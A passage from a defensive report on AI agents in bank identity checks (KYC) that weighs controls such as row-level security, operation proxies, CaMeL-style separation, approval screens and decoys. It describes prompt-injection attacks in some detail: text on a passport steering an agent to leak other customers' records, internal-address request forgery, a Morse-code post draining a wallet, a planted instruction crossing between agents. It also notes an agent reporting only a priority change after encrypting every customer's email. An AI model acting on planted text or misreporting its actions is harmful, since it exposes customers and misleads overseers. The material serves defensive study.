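Banks usually have read-only access to credit bureaus, but a search may still leave a trace on the person's credit file, and the bureau may charge for it. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, lists running up the victim's bills as one of the attackers' goals and calls it "denial of cash". An applicant would gain little by making an agent repeat paid searches hundreds of times, but a competitor or a vandal might find that worthwhile.

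Credentials are the most serious entry because they can extend an attacker's access to all the others. An attacker with a key to the messaging system can use it from their own computer if the system accepts outside connections, and the key keeps working after the bank switches off the agent. The agent doesn't need to see keys, since the software that runs its tools can hold them. But keys end up in databases and configuration files, and the support agent in TrendAI's test could read a whole table of them. Dehghantanha lists overly broad API tokens as a common way for attackers to move from one system to the next.

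Splitting the work between agents helps only if what they can pass to each other is tightly restricted. TrendAI warns that an agent that reads a document containing a malicious instruction can pass the instruction on as free text, and a second agent with permission to write may then carry it out. The second agent has not seen the document and receives the request from inside the bank's own system, so it may trust the request more than if it had come from the applicant. A shared memory, as in the AWS and IBM blueprint, could have the same effect without any message.

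### Requests to internal addresses

Many internal systems rely on outsiders being unable to connect to them. Server-side request forgery is an attack that bypasses this protection by making a server send a request that the attacker could not send directly. It is older than AI agents and usually involves a web service that fetches whatever address a user gives it.

Suppose a Design C agent checks where an applicant works by opening the website on her employer's letter, and she replaces that website with the address of an internal page. The agent runs inside the bank's network, so the page opens, and its contents may appear in the summary of her application. This attack needs no hidden instruction and would also work against a simple program that opened the printed address. A model that an attacker can steer is more dangerous because it could also choose an address that isn't on the letter,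 try several, or send data as well as fetch it. On large cloud platforms, servers can get temporary credentials from a fixed internal address, which makes that address an obvious target if the operator hasn't protected it.

Kroll describes a variant that needs no web addresses. A chatbot lets users invite colleagues by email, which it does by calling an internal API that manages user accounts. That API can also assign roles and delete users, and a user who can steer the model may get it to call those functions too. Kroll classes this as request forgery, though it could equally be called excessive permission, since the chatbot's designers connected it to the API.

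A bank's customer API could easily have the same problem. The agent needs the API to create a record, but the same API may also raise limits, change a risk rating or merge two customers. Whether the agent can use those functions depends on its credentials and on how its tools are written. An applicant who manipulates the agent could do much less through a "create customer" tool that accepts only a few fields than through a general tool that sends any request to the API.

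Kroll wrote its examples for illustration and says it simplified some of them. It also reports that 92% of its security assessments of AI systems found a prompt-injection vulnerability, but Kroll sells those assessments, and the figure dates from 2024. The figure doesn't show how many of the systems had tools worth attacking.

### Attacks on working systems

No public incident database appears to list a confirmed case in which hidden instructions changed how a working KYC system behaved. The KYC entries concern fake documents and faces. OECD's *AI-Generated Fake IDs Bypass Crypto Exchange KYC Checks* (2024) covers the OnlyFake service. OECD's *AI Deepfake Tools Bypass KYC, Fueling Financial Fraud in Crypto and Banking* (2026) reports that a darknet seller offers software that changes a person's face and voice in real time.

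Some of these frauds opened accounts and caused losses. OECD's *AI-Manipulated Images Used to Bypass Facial Recognition in Bank Fraud Scheme* (2026) reports that a group in Japan used AI-altered face images to open bank accounts and take out loans, and that police made arrests. The AI Incident Database, another public collection, has an entry on a Hong Kong syndicate that allegedly opened accounts with AI-generated face composites. In all four cases, the attackers deceived the check about who they were, and none of the entries mentions instructions to a model.

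*When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes the same division. It sorts attacks on financial AI into 17 types, with prompt injection in one group and the use of deepfakes against KYC checks in another. An instruction on a passport belongs to both groups, so a bank that assigned them to different teams might have neither team looking for it.

The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. Incident databases depend largely on press reports, and banks have little reason to publicise a leak they can handle quietly. Such an attack would also be hard to recognise because the agent uses its own account and approved tools, so the logs may show only routine work. But few banks seem to have deployed agents with this much access, so there may have been little to attack.

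The most similar confirmed loss involved cryptocurrency. In May 2026, an attacker posted a message in Morse code on X that got two AI agents, Grok and Bankrbot, to transfer 3 billion DRB tokens out of a wallet. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) values the tokens at $150,000 to $200,000. No KYC check was involved, but the agents took input from the public and had authority over someone else's money.

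## Limiting what the model can reach and do

Access controls run in ordinary software outside the model, so the wording of a document has no effect on them.

The main principle is least privilege, which means giving each component only the access its job needs. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) find this principle hard to apply to general-purpose agents, because nobody knows what such an agent will need until the user types a request. It is easier to apply to a KYC agent, which does the same job for every applicant, so engineers can set its permissions before it processes any documents.

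### Why firewalls, containers and table permissions miss the attack

A web application firewall checks incoming requests for signs of an attack, such as SQL commands or malformed headers. The passport in TrendAI's test arrived as an ordinary image upload. The attacker's words became text only after OCR inside the system, and that text contained no code for a filter to recognise.

A container restricts what a program can do to the computer it runs on. That would help if hidden text got the agent to install software or open unrelated files. But the passport attack used the agent's normal database connection, which a container has to allow for the system to work.

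Table permissions determine which tables an account can read or change. TrendAI points out that a support agent has no reason to read a table of authentication tokens, so denying access to that table would have prevented the token theft. Table permissions wouldn't have prevented the passport leak, because the stolen rows were in a table the agent was allowed to use. They also don't control what an account writes to a table it is allowed to change.

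Rules that rank tools by risk have a similar gap. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026), a comparison of defences, scores each tool for severity, from 3 for writing a file up to 9 for changing a configuration. The paper acknowledges that the score depends on the tool, not the content, so writing a false statement to a file still scores 3. Saving a passport record would presumably score low too, even if it contained other people's details.

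### Row-level security

Row-level security is a database rule that limits which rows of a table an account can see or change. In PostgreSQL, an administrator writes a condition, such as "the row's customer number equals the current customer's", and the database applies it to every query on that table. If hidden text leads the agent to request the ten most recent passports, the database returns only the applicant's own.

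Giving the model the same access as the user it serves closes most of the privilege gap between them. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) recommends this for a booking assistant.

Row-level security rules work only if the database can reliably tell who the current customer is. The bank's code commonly puts the customer number in a session setting before the agent starts, but in PostgreSQL an ordinary account can change such a setting. If the agent can send any SQL, a hidden instruction could get it to enter someone else's number. A login tied to one customer avoids this, and so does a tool that doesn't accept raw SQL. PostgreSQL also exempts superusers and, by default, the table's owner from row-level security, so a bank that connects its agent through the owner's account gets no protection from the rules unless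 it changes that default.

TrendAI's passport system couldn't have used this control as built, because it ran on SQLite, which has neither user accounts nor row-level security. The researchers would have had to change databases or give each application its own database file.

Row-level security also hides the rows a bank needs to check whether a new applicant's passport number already belongs to a customer. A small function with wider access could do the comparison and return only yes or no. The answer should go to the bank's code, not to the applicant, who could otherwise use it to find out whether someone else is a customer.

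### Separate accounts, short-lived credentials and blocked traffic

TrendAI recommends splitting the work between a read agent, which can query the database but not change it, and a write agent, which can change only a few columns. The agents communicate through a typed handoff, a message with a fixed set of fields, each limited to one kind of value. In the support ticket example, the message contains a ticket number and a priority of 1, 2 or 3. These fields can't hold a sentence, so an instruction in a ticket can't pass from one agent to the other.

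This works better for tickets than for passports, because a passport record has to contain names, so the handoff needs text fields. Suppose the read agent processes the attacker's passport and can also query the passport table. It could still fetch other customers' details and put them in the authority field, and the write agent would save the message because it has all the right fields. To prevent this attack, the bank has to separate the agent that reads the applicant's document from any agent that can read other customers' records.

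Short-lived credentials are logins that expire after minutes or hours, which limits how long a stolen key is useful. Expiry alone would have made no difference in the passport attack, which involved no stolen key and finished within a single run. These credentials are more useful if the bank issues a new one for each application and limits it to that application's records, which has much the same effect as row-level security.

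Blocking outbound traffic lets the agent's computer connect only to approved addresses. This prevents an agent from sending records to an attacker's server and, if the list also covers internal addresses, from opening internal pages it doesn't need. It wouldn't have helped in the passport test, where the data left through the confirmation page. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe the same limit for an agent that answers questions about a database. Isolating its code stops it from contacting outside servers, but its answers can still leak data.

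### A proxy that allows only listed operations

TrendAI also proposes putting a proxy between the agent and the MCP server to block any operation that isn't on a list. Each entry specifies a type of operation, a table and a column. When a support ticket got TrendAI's agent to encrypt every customer's email address, the agent had to switch on a database extension and rewrite the email column. A list that allowed only changes to a ticket's priority would have blocked both steps.

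The agent should be limited to a list of permitted operations, because a list of forbidden operations can miss one, as happened with AWS's PostgreSQL server. For third-party components, TrendAI also recommends that engineers read the source code and pin the exact version they have checked. The supposedly read-only server's documentation described a protection that its code didn't provide, and pinning prevents a later download from replacing the checked version unnoticed.

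Whether the passport attack succeeds depends on how narrow the list of permitted operations is. If the list allows the agent to read the passport table and insert rows in it, the theft consists of one permitted read and one permitted write. An operation such as "save these fields for the current application" is much safer, because if the bank's software supplies the application number, the agent can't read records or choose a different one to write to.

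*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) measures the drawbacks of a gate on an agent's tool calls in a related setting. A language model drafts the gate's rules from a company's written policy, and ordinary code repairs or rejects faulty drafts. The finished gate checks each tool call without a model, using what the user has said and what tools have returned, never the agent's own claims.

A test of the gate used the banking part of AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an assistant handles a customer's payments while exposed to planted text meant to divert it. One rule allowed payments only to people the user had named or had paid before. The attack succeeded in 46.5% of 288 runs without the gate and in none with it. The share of normal tasks completed fell from 79.2% to 70.8%, but with only 16 tasks that difference could be chance.

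The gate sometimes blocked legitimate tasks. In one, the user asked the assistant to pay a bill, and the payee's account number appeared only in the bill. The rule cannot distinguish that number from one an attacker has planted. KYC should produce fewer such conflicts because, although the values in a new record come from the applicant's document, the bank knows which record the agent should write to before anyone opens the document.

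Badly written rules can also block legitimate actions. One draft rule in Yu and colleagues' work required the agent to authenticate the user before taking any action, which blocked the lookups it needed for authentication. Their code found structural faults in 37% of the draft rules for an airline and 13% of those for a retailer. A bank that generates rules this way should test that ordinary applications still get through.

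Companies have started to sell gates like this. IT Finanzmagazin's *Sumsub KYA Update soll KI-Agenten kontrollierbarer machen* (2026) describes a filter between agents and data sources from the identity verification company Sumsub. It removes personal data before it reaches the agent and can require a live face check before a sensitive action. Removing other customers' details would have stopped the passport attack, but an extraction agent needs the applicant's own details, so the filter would have to distinguish the applicant's record from other customers' records. The article gives no test results.

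### Designs that separate reading from acting

A bank can also prevent the model that reads a document from choosing any actions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues state that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, it should be impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful side effects.

The dual-model pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023, splits the work between a privileged model, which plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined model, which reads that text but has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's answer under a label, such as VAR1, and shows the privileged model only the label. The privileged model can call a tool to save VAR1 as the surname, and the software fills in the real value when it runs the call. In this design, the note on TrendAI's passport would reach only a model that can't query anything.

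The drawback is that the privileged model can't base decisions on the document's contents. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) relaxes this restriction by letting the quarantined model pass on numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a fixed list, but never free text. For a passport, the quarantined model might report that the holder is over 18, that the document hasn't expired and that the issuing country is France. The privileged model would still handle the name as a label.

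This defence stopped the attacks on all three agents tested. Without it, attacks succeeded in 63% of a calendar assistant's email threads and 98.9% of a bug-fixing agent's runs. The calendar assistant and a shopping agent completed about as many tasks as before. The bug-fixing agent's task success rate fell from 68.3% to 45.0%, probably because bug reports explain the problem in prose that the privileged model could no longer read.

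This protects the choice of actions but doesn't ensure that the values are true. A hidden instruction could still get the quarantined model to report that a 16-year-old is over 18, and Jacob and colleagues say their method doesn't prevent this kind of deception.

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, extends the dual-model pattern. The privileged model writes a short program before any model reads the untrusted data. For a passport, the program might fetch the OCR text, have the quarantined model extract the fields and save them. Text hidden in the passport can't add a step because the program is already written.

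Text on the document can still influence the values that the program uses. If the program looks up the passport number to find duplicates, an attacker could print another customer's number and make the lookup return that customer's record. CaMeL also tracks where each value came from, so it can keep other customers' data out of anything the applicant will see if the bank adds a policy requiring this.

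CaMeL can fail when several agents work together, as Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) show in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*. They built a system in which one agent read a database of job applicants, another sent messages and a third coordinated them. Each agent ran CaMeL. A user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of the applicants, but the database contained a planted instruction to send the data to an outside email address. The coordinator's program pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the request as trusted, so its planning model read the planted instruction and added an email to the outside address.

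A Design C system that passes findings between agents as prose would have the same weakness. The researchers solve this by sending instructions and data separately. The receiving agent's planning model reads only the instructions, and the software blocks any instruction that contains a tool's output. Over 949 test cases for each of five models, attacks succeeded on average in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and none with the separate channels. The attacks were weak by current standards, since none worked on GPT-5.5 even without protection.

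Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the effect on task completion using 112 tasks about industrial equipment. The table gives the share completed, with margins of error of roughly 6 to 9 percentage points.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | With separate channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 48.2% |
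| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | 26.8% |

CaMeL lowered scores by an average of 21.6 points, with drops ranging from 5 to 44 points. Yu and colleagues report that scores fell by 3 to 32 points in CaMeL's original evaluation, which used other tasks.

Most failures happened because the planning model had to commit to a program before it saw any data, and the need for another step became clear only later. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) found the same limit in agents that operate a computer through its screen. These agents' success depended on how well the planning model could foresee the starting conditions and possible failures.

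These losses would probably be smaller for passports, where the steps hardly vary. A bank's engineers can write one program and reuse it, so a model doesn't need to write a new one for every passport.

### Letting ordinary code write the record

Such a program is a version of Design A, where the model only returns fields. The bank's code saves them under the application number from the applicant's login session, and the confirmation page displays that one row.

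TrendAI says that its extraction agent needed to read and write the passport table to do its job, which was to extract fields, save them and show them to the customer. But only the extraction requires a language model, and extraction doesn't require access to the database. Ordinary code could save the fields and show them to the customer.

The drawback is the extra programming that Design B avoids. This is a small job for a passport with about ten fields, but a larger one for company accounts, where the documents determine which further checks are needed. An agent could still choose those checks if it worked from typed values and never saw the documents.

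Each document should also get its own conversation with the model. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend this for software that screens CVs, so that a candidate who hides instructions in a CV can affect only their own score. In a KYC check, it would prevent instructions hidden in an employer's letter from changing how the model reads the passport.

### Free text in typed fields

Code can check most passport fields strictly. A date of birth must be a date, a nationality must be on a list of country codes, and a passport number must be a short string of letters and digits. The authority field is harder to check because it accepts ordinary text.

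A length limit of 60 characters would still let an attacker steal one customer's details with each upload. For example, the specimen passport in the international passport standard is in the name of Anna Maria Eriksson and has the number L898902C3. Her full name, passport number and date of birth fit in 40 characters.

A list of permitted issuing authorities works well for the United States, which has only one. The list is harder to maintain for Germany, where local offices issue the documents. If no rule requires recording the office, the bank could drop that field and keep only the issuing country.

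Another option is to compare each value with the document it is supposed to come from. The attacker doesn't know the other customers' details when she prepares her passport, so they can't be in its text. Code that accepted an authority only if the same words appeared in the OCR output would have rejected the stolen records. The check would have to allow for different date formats, and it would reject some honest applications in which the model had corrected an OCR error. An attacker could also print a long list of common names and have the agent copy the one that matched a customer, though this would leak very little information at a time. Nobody appears to have published a test of this check against the passport attack.

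### The passport check digit

A passport's machine-readable lines include check digits, which allow software to detect mistakes. To calculate the passport number's check digit, software gives each digit its own value and each letter a value from 10 for A to 35 for Z. It multiplies these values by 7, 3 and 1 in a repeating pattern and adds the results. The last digit of the total is the check digit.

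| Character | L | 8 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 2 | C | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 21 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 2 | 12 | 3 |
| Weight | 7 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Product | 147 | 24 | 9 | 56 | 27 | 0 | 14 | 36 | 3 |

The products add up to 316, so the check digit is 6. If OCR misreads the final 3 as an 8, the total becomes 321 and the digit no longer matches. The check always catches one digit replacing another, but it misses some errors that involve letters. For example, reading the L as a 1 lowers the total by 140, to 176, which also ends in 6.

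Check digits also cover the dates of birth and expiry, but not the holder's name. The issuing authority doesn't appear in the machine-readable lines. In TrendAI's attack, every check digit on the passport could have been correct.

The check digit formula is public, so a forger can calculate a valid digit for any number. A passport's machine-readable lines are more useful for detecting when an applicant has steered the model. If a hidden instruction makes the model return 2004 as the birth year of a 16-year-old born in 2010, ordinary code that reads the lines will still get 2010, and the bank can send the mismatch to a person. To avoid this, the applicant would have to alter the lines too, which would make the passport a forgery that other checks might catch.

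### Reading the signed chip

Most countries now issue passports with a chip that holds a copy of the machine-readable data and the holder's portrait, digitally signed by the issuing country. An app on a phone held against the passport can unlock the chip using details from the printed page, read the data, and check the signature. The check fails if anyone has changed even one character of the data.

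Reading a passport's chip helps against instructions written on the page mainly because the applicant can't write anything in the chip's signed data. A bank that takes the name, number and dates from the chip doesn't need to show the passport to a language model, so a note on the page has no effect.

There are several limits:

- The signature shows that the data is unchanged, but someone could copy signed data to another chip. Some passports have a further test that detects copies.
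- A thief can present a genuine passport, so the bank still has to compare the applicant's face with the portrait. It also needs a separate check for passports that their owners have reported stolen.
- The bank needs the issuing country's certificates to check the signature, and some are hard to obtain.
- The applicant needs a suitable phone and an app, so a web page that accepts uploads can't do this.

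The fallback to photographs may be the largest gap. Chips break and some phones can't read them, so many banks will accept a photograph instead. An attacker can claim that the chip doesn't work. A bank that allows this has to protect the photograph route as if the chip didn't exist. Chip checks also don't help with employers' letters or trust deeds, which have no chips.

### The passport attack against each control

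The table shows which controls would stop the attack on TrendAI's system, and where. No one appears to have rerun the attack with these controls in place, so the results are inferences from how each control works.

| Control | Does the attack still work? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Web firewall | Yes | The upload is an ordinary image |
| Container | Yes | The agent uses its approved database connection |
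| Table permissions | Yes, if the agent may read the passport table | The stolen rows are in that table |
| Blocked outbound traffic | Yes | The data leaves through the confirmation page |
| Short-lived credentials | Yes, unless each covers only one application | The attack finishes before they expire |
| Row-level security | No, stops at the read | The query returns only the attacker's row |
| Separate read and write accounts | Yes, if the agent reading the passport can also read other rows | The write agent saves what it receives |
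| Typed handoff with a text authority field | Yes, if the sender can read other rows | The stolen details are valid text |
| Authority limited to a list | Stops at the write for this field | Other text fields remain |
| Proxy that lists tables and columns | Yes, if reading the passport table is on the list | Both steps are permitted |
| Proxy that only saves the current application's fields | No, stops at the read | No operation returns other rows |
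| Dual-model pattern or CaMeL | No, stops before the read | The model that reads the note can't add a query |
| Ordinary code writes the record | No, stops before the read | The model has no tools |
| Check digits | Yes | They don't cover the authority field |
| Chip data only, no photograph | No, stops before OCR | The note never enters the system |

A prompt warning or a classifier might also keep the agent from acting on the note, and a human reviewer might catch the write, but none of these safeguards is certain to work.

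The table's results would change if the attacker wanted to alter her own date of birth. Row-level security, the proxy and ordinary code that writes the record would all let the false date through, because it belongs in her record and has the right format. Reading the date from the chip would prevent this, and comparing it with the machine-readable lines would detect it unless she had changed those too. A bank therefore needs controls that protect other customers' records as well as controls that check the applicant's.

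### Whether language models should read documents at all

Security and identity companies disagree about how strictly banks should limit these models. Bulatov argues that language models must never receive raw documents from applicants. He wants banks to use OCR software that runs on their own computers, gives the same result each time, and leaves a record an auditor can follow. His company, OCR Studio, sells that kind of software.

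Simonchik draws the opposite conclusion from the same demonstration. He would keep AI in KYC but separate extraction from execution, and sharply limit the agent's tools and its ability to write without approval. His employer, Incode, sells a product that looks for fraudulent documents and reports that it detected 100% of them on the company's own test set, compared with 40% for standard identity checks.

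That figure is probably weak evidence about hidden instructions. Incode describes the target as AI-generated and "injection-based" fraud, and "injection" here probably has the identity industry's meaning of false images. Part of the product is a model that reads images and text, so an applicant might try to steer its verdict too.

TrendAI argues that no single control is enough and proposes combining fixed rules, such as row-level security and the proxy, with prompt warnings, classifiers and monitoring. TrendAI sells security products, but a bank can build most of the fixed rules itself with its database's features and some custom code.

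Under all three positions, an agent that reads applicants' documents would lose broad database access. The remaining disagreement is over whether a model without tools may read those documents. Bulatov's case against allowing this is weaker, because his most serious examples depend on a model that can query a database. Replacing the model with OCR also doesn't remove hidden text, which a later agent could read in the stored record.

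His advice is still practical for passports, because a bank gains little from using a language model to read them. Employers' letters vary much more, so without a model the bank would need staff to read them or software that can find the salary and the employer's name in any format. A model without tools, whose output passes through ordinary code, is a reasonable choice for these letters.

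## Human review and monitoring

A person can intervene in a KYC check at three points: when the bank accepts or rejects the applicant's identity, when an agent is about to make an unusual tool call, and after an alert. These checks are separate, and passing one is little evidence of passing the others.

In an identity review, a compliance officer looks at the passport, the selfie, the extracted fields and the screening results. An officer reviewing the application in TrendAI's passport test could have been right to approve it, since the attacker might have used her own passport. The review file wouldn't normally include the database query that fetched other customers' records. An officer who read the authority field closely might notice other customers' names there, but the confirmation page would already have shown them to the attacker.

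With action approval, software pauses the agent before a tool call and asks a person to allow it. This can stop a theft, but it doesn't help the reviewer judge whether the passport is genuine. An investigation after an alert comes too late to prevent the first disclosure, but it can prevent the next one and identify who was affected.

Kyndryl's statement that a human makes the final decision in Incore Bank's system refers to identity review and doesn't show whether anyone approves the agents' queries.

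### What an approval screen has to show

TrendAI recommends holding risky operations until a person confirms them on a screen that shows the raw tool call, the affected table and the number of rows. The agent's own description isn't enough, because the hidden text that caused the operation can also shape the description. In the email-encryption test, the agent reported only that it had set a ticket's priority.

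A raw command can still be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found 31 in which the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect. Showing the number of rows a command would change tells the reviewer part of that effect. An SQL command that changes every customer's address may differ from one that changes a single customer's by one missing condition, which a busy reviewer can easily overlook, but a count of 400,000 rows is harder to miss.

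The reviewer also needs the values. In the passport attack, only the contents of the authority field would have looked wrong.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, compared four versions of an approval screen. The 80 volunteers, 20 per version, each approved or denied 12 actions proposed by an agent. Half of the actions broke the user's rules. Many of these looked harmless, such as sending a file to an approved auditor after an earlier step had put forbidden data in it.

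| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Exact call, the user's rules and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, linked by a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

People who saw the exact call approved fewer unsafe actions than those who saw a short description, and people who also saw the rules and the earlier steps approved fewer still. The statement in the last row came from separate software that recorded the agent's actions without using the agent's account of them. Its advantage over the plain log is uncertain, with a plausible range from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. Even with the best screen, people approved about one in four unsafe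 actions. The volunteers were unpaid and recruited through social media, so trained bank staff may do better.

TrendAI wants approvals to be rare so that reviewers pay attention to each one. It would require approval only for schema changes, bulk changes and writes outside the agent's normal job. The passport attack would not have reached a reviewer under that rule, because both of its steps were routine for that agent. A bank could also require approval for any query that returns another customer's row, but software that can recognise such a query can block it. Approval is more useful for actions that are sometimes legitimate, such as merging two customer records or correcting a date of birth on an open account.

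### How often reviewers miss problems

Face matching is one of the best-measured parts of identity review. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) asked Australian passport officers to compare photos with people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14% of the photos that showed somebody else. On another test they did no better than students, and officers with longer service were no more accurate. Some officers were very accurate, so a bank may gain more from testing candidates' face matching than from relying on experience.

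Reviewers are more likely to miss fraud when it is rare. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier experiment in which people missed 25% of mismatches when half of the face pairs were mismatched, and nearly 50% when only a tenth were. Most bank applicants are honest, so bank reviewers also see few mismatches.

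Software advice improves reviewers' average accuracy but also makes them more likely to repeat the software's mistakes. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) had 129 members of the public judge 78 pairs of faces, first alone and then after seeing a program's answer. The participants knew the program was right 92.3% of the time. Their accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9%, still below the program's, so they would have done better to accept every answer. On the six pairs that the program got wrong, their accuracy fell by 31% to 45% of its starting level, depending on how long they had seen the faces.

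Psychologists call over-reliance on automated systems automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when doing so took extra effort. A KYC screen that lets reviewers accept a field with one click but requires a written reason for changing it would create the same incentive to leave errors uncorrected.

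The bias may be weaker among professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that many studies reporting the bias used paid online workers with no stake in the task. It also collected four studies that found no such bias, all of which tested experts on work that resembled their own.

Experienced loan reviewers rarely spotted forged paperwork in *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (Ren, Shen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used AI agents to change the name, address and account numbers in 47 genuine financial documents, then gave the 134 forgeries to three reviewers without saying that anyone had altered them. Of the 132 judgements returned, 14 (10.6%) included a concern that pointed to a real edit. All 14 were about mismatched numbers, and none of the reviewers' complaints about a document's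 appearance identified an edit. Reviewers reported mismatched numbers in 9 of 23 cases where the mismatch was within one file and in 5 of 78 where it was between files.

The study had three reviewers and no genuine documents for comparison, so it can't give a general detection rate, and its lead author works for a company that sells forgery detection. The pattern is still useful, because ordinary code can compare account numbers across files, a task that tires people. A bank could leave the comparison to software and have people phone the employer or the issuing bank.

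The largest test of how well people review tool calls comes from programming. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked through ordinary permission prompts until the researchers replaced one with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more prompts. In normal use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents, which suggests they think harder about a whole plan than about each step.

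Anthropic used the study to justify replacing most of these prompts with a classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. TrendAI insists on a human reviewer because hidden text can also fool a model that approves actions. Both positions have some support. The planted commands weren't written to fool the classifier, and it missed 7% of a tougher set of attacks by the AI safety company Apollo Research, even after Anthropic had strengthened it. A bank could use a classifier to stop obvious problems and have a person review the few actions that are hard to reverse.

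People do even worse when nobody has asked them to check anything. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, had 303 people work with AI assistants that the researchers had secretly compromised. In one task, a hidden note in a CV changed an assistant's ranking of job candidates. With a single disclaimer at the start, 8.6% of participants noticed anything odd, compared with 25% when an alert interrupted their work. Only 2.7% correctly described an attack. (The paper gives conflicting sizes for the groups that saw each warning, so the gap between warnings is less certain than it looks.)

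### Alert fatigue in compliance work

Compliance staff already review every anti-money-laundering alert, and more than 95% of these are false, according to industry estimates cited in *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* (2026). So many false alarms cause alert fatigue, a loss of attention and accuracy. *Dynamic Trust Modulation and Human Oversight in AI-Driven AML Systems* (Diaz, Alsadoon and colleagues, 2025) lists alert fatigue and weak board oversight among the causes of the failures that led to an A$1.3 billion fine for the Australian bank Westpac.

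Diaz and colleagues also note that few studies examine how anti-money-laundering staff work with AI. One is a master's dissertation, Bagashvili's *AI for Anti-Money Laundering* (2025), which compared AI-assisted and manual work by 52 staff at a Georgian bank, including risk assessment at onboarding. It measured speed, accuracy, satisfaction and confidence, but not whether staff notice when a document has steered the AI. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that tests this, so the error rates above come from related tasks.

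An attacker could also tire reviewers deliberately. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's researchers expect attacks designed to wear reviewers down with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries. In KYC, someone could submit dozens of odd but innocent documents before the malicious one.

A bank can test its reviewers by planting known errors in their queue. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends this method, along with rotating staff between tasks. The paper also advises against giving oversight to anyone who benefits from an approval, which in a bank would rule out staff with sales targets for new accounts.

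### Logs, decoys and alert rules

Monitoring starts with a log of every tool call. TrendAI recommends recording the full input and output, the time, and the content that triggered the call. A database's own log may show that the agent's account read ten passports at 14:02, but not which applicant's document the agent was processing. The bank's software should therefore attach the application number and document number to each call. TrendAI warns that MCP servers may not keep such a log by default, so a bank may have to add a proxy that logs the calls.

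The agent must not be able to edit the log. A hash chain adds further protection. Each entry includes a short code calculated from the previous entry, so changing an old entry breaks every later link. Someone who can replace the entire log can recalculate the chain, so the bank should keep a copy elsewhere.

A bank can add a decoy record, a fake customer with a fake passport, to the real table and raise an alert whenever a query returns it. This would work well against the passport attack if the bank kept updating the decoy's date, because TrendAI's hidden note was a request for recent records and would not have returned a decoy created two years ago. PostgreSQL can't run a trigger when someone reads a row, so the proxy would have to check for the decoy in the results it passes to the agent. If it checks before passing them on, it can also withhold them.

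*Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) tested decoys against a small language model acting as the attacker on a mock records service. The model stole the records in all 20 sessions when the service leaked a real key. It failed in all 20 sessions with the leak closed, and in all 20 with the leak closed and a fake key planted in its place. The decoy added no protection beyond closing the leak, but it identified the attacker in 19 of 20 sessions. In an earlier trial, a model ignored decoys placed beside a real leak, so a decoy has to be where the attacker will look.

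Decoys can also lock out legitimate users. In another of Ghifiardi's trials, an AI agent that already had the correct key used the fake one instead and lost its access. He recommends narrow, reversible responses, such as blocking one client for 15 minutes.

TrendAI considers software that learns normal behaviour unreliable, because a model's legitimate behaviour varies so much. Fixed rules are simpler, and it suggests alerts when an agent changes a table's structure, queries a table outside its job, sends a query that contains COMMIT followed by a write, or exceeds a ceiling on tool calls for one task. The passport attack might not have triggered any of these alerts, because the agent stayed in its own table and a theft of that kind could take only two calls. A limit on the number of rows returned would work better. An extraction agent should never receive more than one customer's record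 per application, so a second row can trigger the alert.

The alert can then trigger automatic withdrawal of the agent's credentials. In one of Ghifiardi's tests, the service refused a client's valid key within 303 milliseconds of that client logging in to a decoy, while another client completed all 100 of its requests. A model usually takes longer than that to write its next tool call, so withdrawal might come between the read and the write, although the delay was measured only once, in a small laboratory. But if every application uses the same service account, withdrawing its credentials stops onboarding for everyone.

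### One passport, from alert to containment

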